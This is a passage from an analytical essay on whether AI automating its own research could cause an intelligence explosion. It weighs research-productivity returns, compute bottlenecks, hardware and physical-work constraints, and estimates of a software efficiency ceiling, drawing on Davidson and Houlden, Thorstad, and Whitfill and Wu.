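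β already measures falling productivity, so a defender can accept all of these examples and ask whether *r* is still above 1. For chips, *r* was about 5, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times over 43 years while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. If chips could have done their own research, without people or factories, their progress would have accelerated despite the 18-fold fall in productivity. Thorstad's best-known example therefore doesn't count against an explosion in the way he suggests.

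He could reasonably answer that a chip with twice the transistors is not twice as intelligent. He asks people who claim that machine intelligence has already grown by a factor of millions for a clearer notion of intelligence. The same question applies to AI software, where estimates of *r* are much closer to 1 than to 5.

Davidson and Houlden also defend a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. They think there is about a 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, software improvements alone would bring more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. They give about a 20% chance to ten years of progress in one year, and think that thirty years of progress in one year would require a completely new kind of AI. In their model, the acceleration eventually ends. An extended burst of that size would not meet Thorstad's definition of a singularity, and he gives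 no reason to think it impossible.

### Experiments

AI researchers need computers for their experiments as well as for their thinking. Davidson and Houlden's baseline formula gives labour and computing equal weight:

research input = labour^0.5 × computing^0.5

If AI replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that each thought 30 times as fast, research labour would increase 900-fold. Davidson and Houlden calculate that progress would be only about 15 times as fast without extra computing for experiments. Faster thinking contributes a factor of 5.5, while extra copies contribute only 2.8 because they duplicate one another's work. After considering other methods, they settle on a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

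Whether progress accelerates at all can also depend on computing. In the worked case with λ at 0.6, giving labour only half the weight cuts its effective exponent to 0.3. That is below β, so each doubling would take about 15% more time than the last, instead of 7% less. The 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's own estimate already accounts for computing's role.

Equal weights are a guess. In interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, AI researchers said they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, which implies a weight of only about 0.2 for computing. That estimate may not apply to a vast AI workforce sharing the same machines, because the question was about a small lab with less computing power.

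If labour and computing can't replace each other well, the limit is much stricter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily one replaces the other, using the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more computing the companies bought per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. The resulting measure is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do.

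Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted computing directly and −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. The two estimates differ because chips get cheaper each year, while the largest models grow so fast that a full-size experiment gets more expensive.

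The study's 27 data points are too few to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. A wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio stayed the same over time, but it could distort both results if the true ratio changed. The first result is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method in one of their own checks.

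Eth and Davidson think AI could work around the shortage of computing power, because better algorithms reduce how much experiments and training runs need. That helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models. But if the benefits of some methods appear only in full-size models, and those models keep growing, the saving disappears.

### Chips, power and physical work

Models of a software-only intelligence explosion hold the number of chips fixed, which removes chip factories from the feedback loop. The machine still depends on the people who built its hardware, but it can improve for a while without more chips.

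How long this could last depends on whether better algorithms need larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Let *T* be the computing available for training, and suppose that

capability = *T* × (*A* or *T*, whichever is smaller)

Better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until someone supplies more computing. Evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones gives this some support. But the difference could also be a side effect of companies' choices, since they had little reason to look for methods suited to fixed hardware while their computing power kept growing.

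In this example, dependence on people does create a ceiling, as premise 2 requires. But the ceiling depends on how many chips the factories have made, not on how intelligent the engineers are, so it need not be at the human level.

Growth in hardware still depends on people. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and these make AI more capable. This loop is already running, but it is slower than software research because it requires construction, power supplies and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

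Machines would have to take over physical work to close this loop themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the growth model to technology in general by dividing research into thinking (weighted 0.7) and physical labour and equipment (weighted 0.3), based on labour's share of American research spending. With a hundred times as much thinking and the same laboratories, research input would rise about 25-fold. But keeping the physical side fixed would also cut the returns to more thinking by 30%, reducing an *r* of 1.2 to 0.84.

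### Where the ceiling might be

Software can't improve forever on a fixed set of computers. Davidson and Houlden note that no software will ever make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. They estimate how far away the limit is by starting with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations. If the first AI able to do all AI research needs 10²⁸ operations to train, it learns about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person does. The brain's existence suggests that AI can close at least this gap.

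People are probably not the most efficient learners possible either. They don't live long enough to take in much data for the size of their brains, and an AI expert spends many years learning other things. Davidson and Houlden add up such factors and put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system. They describe this estimate as partly guesswork and one of the largest uncertainties in their model.

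They represent the limit by letting *r* fall by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings and progress slows from then on, so most of the improvement would come after the acceleration had ended.

The simulation starts with AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company. It therefore assumes that people can build such a system and that AI can surpass humans at research. It estimates how much further the system could improve, and how quickly.
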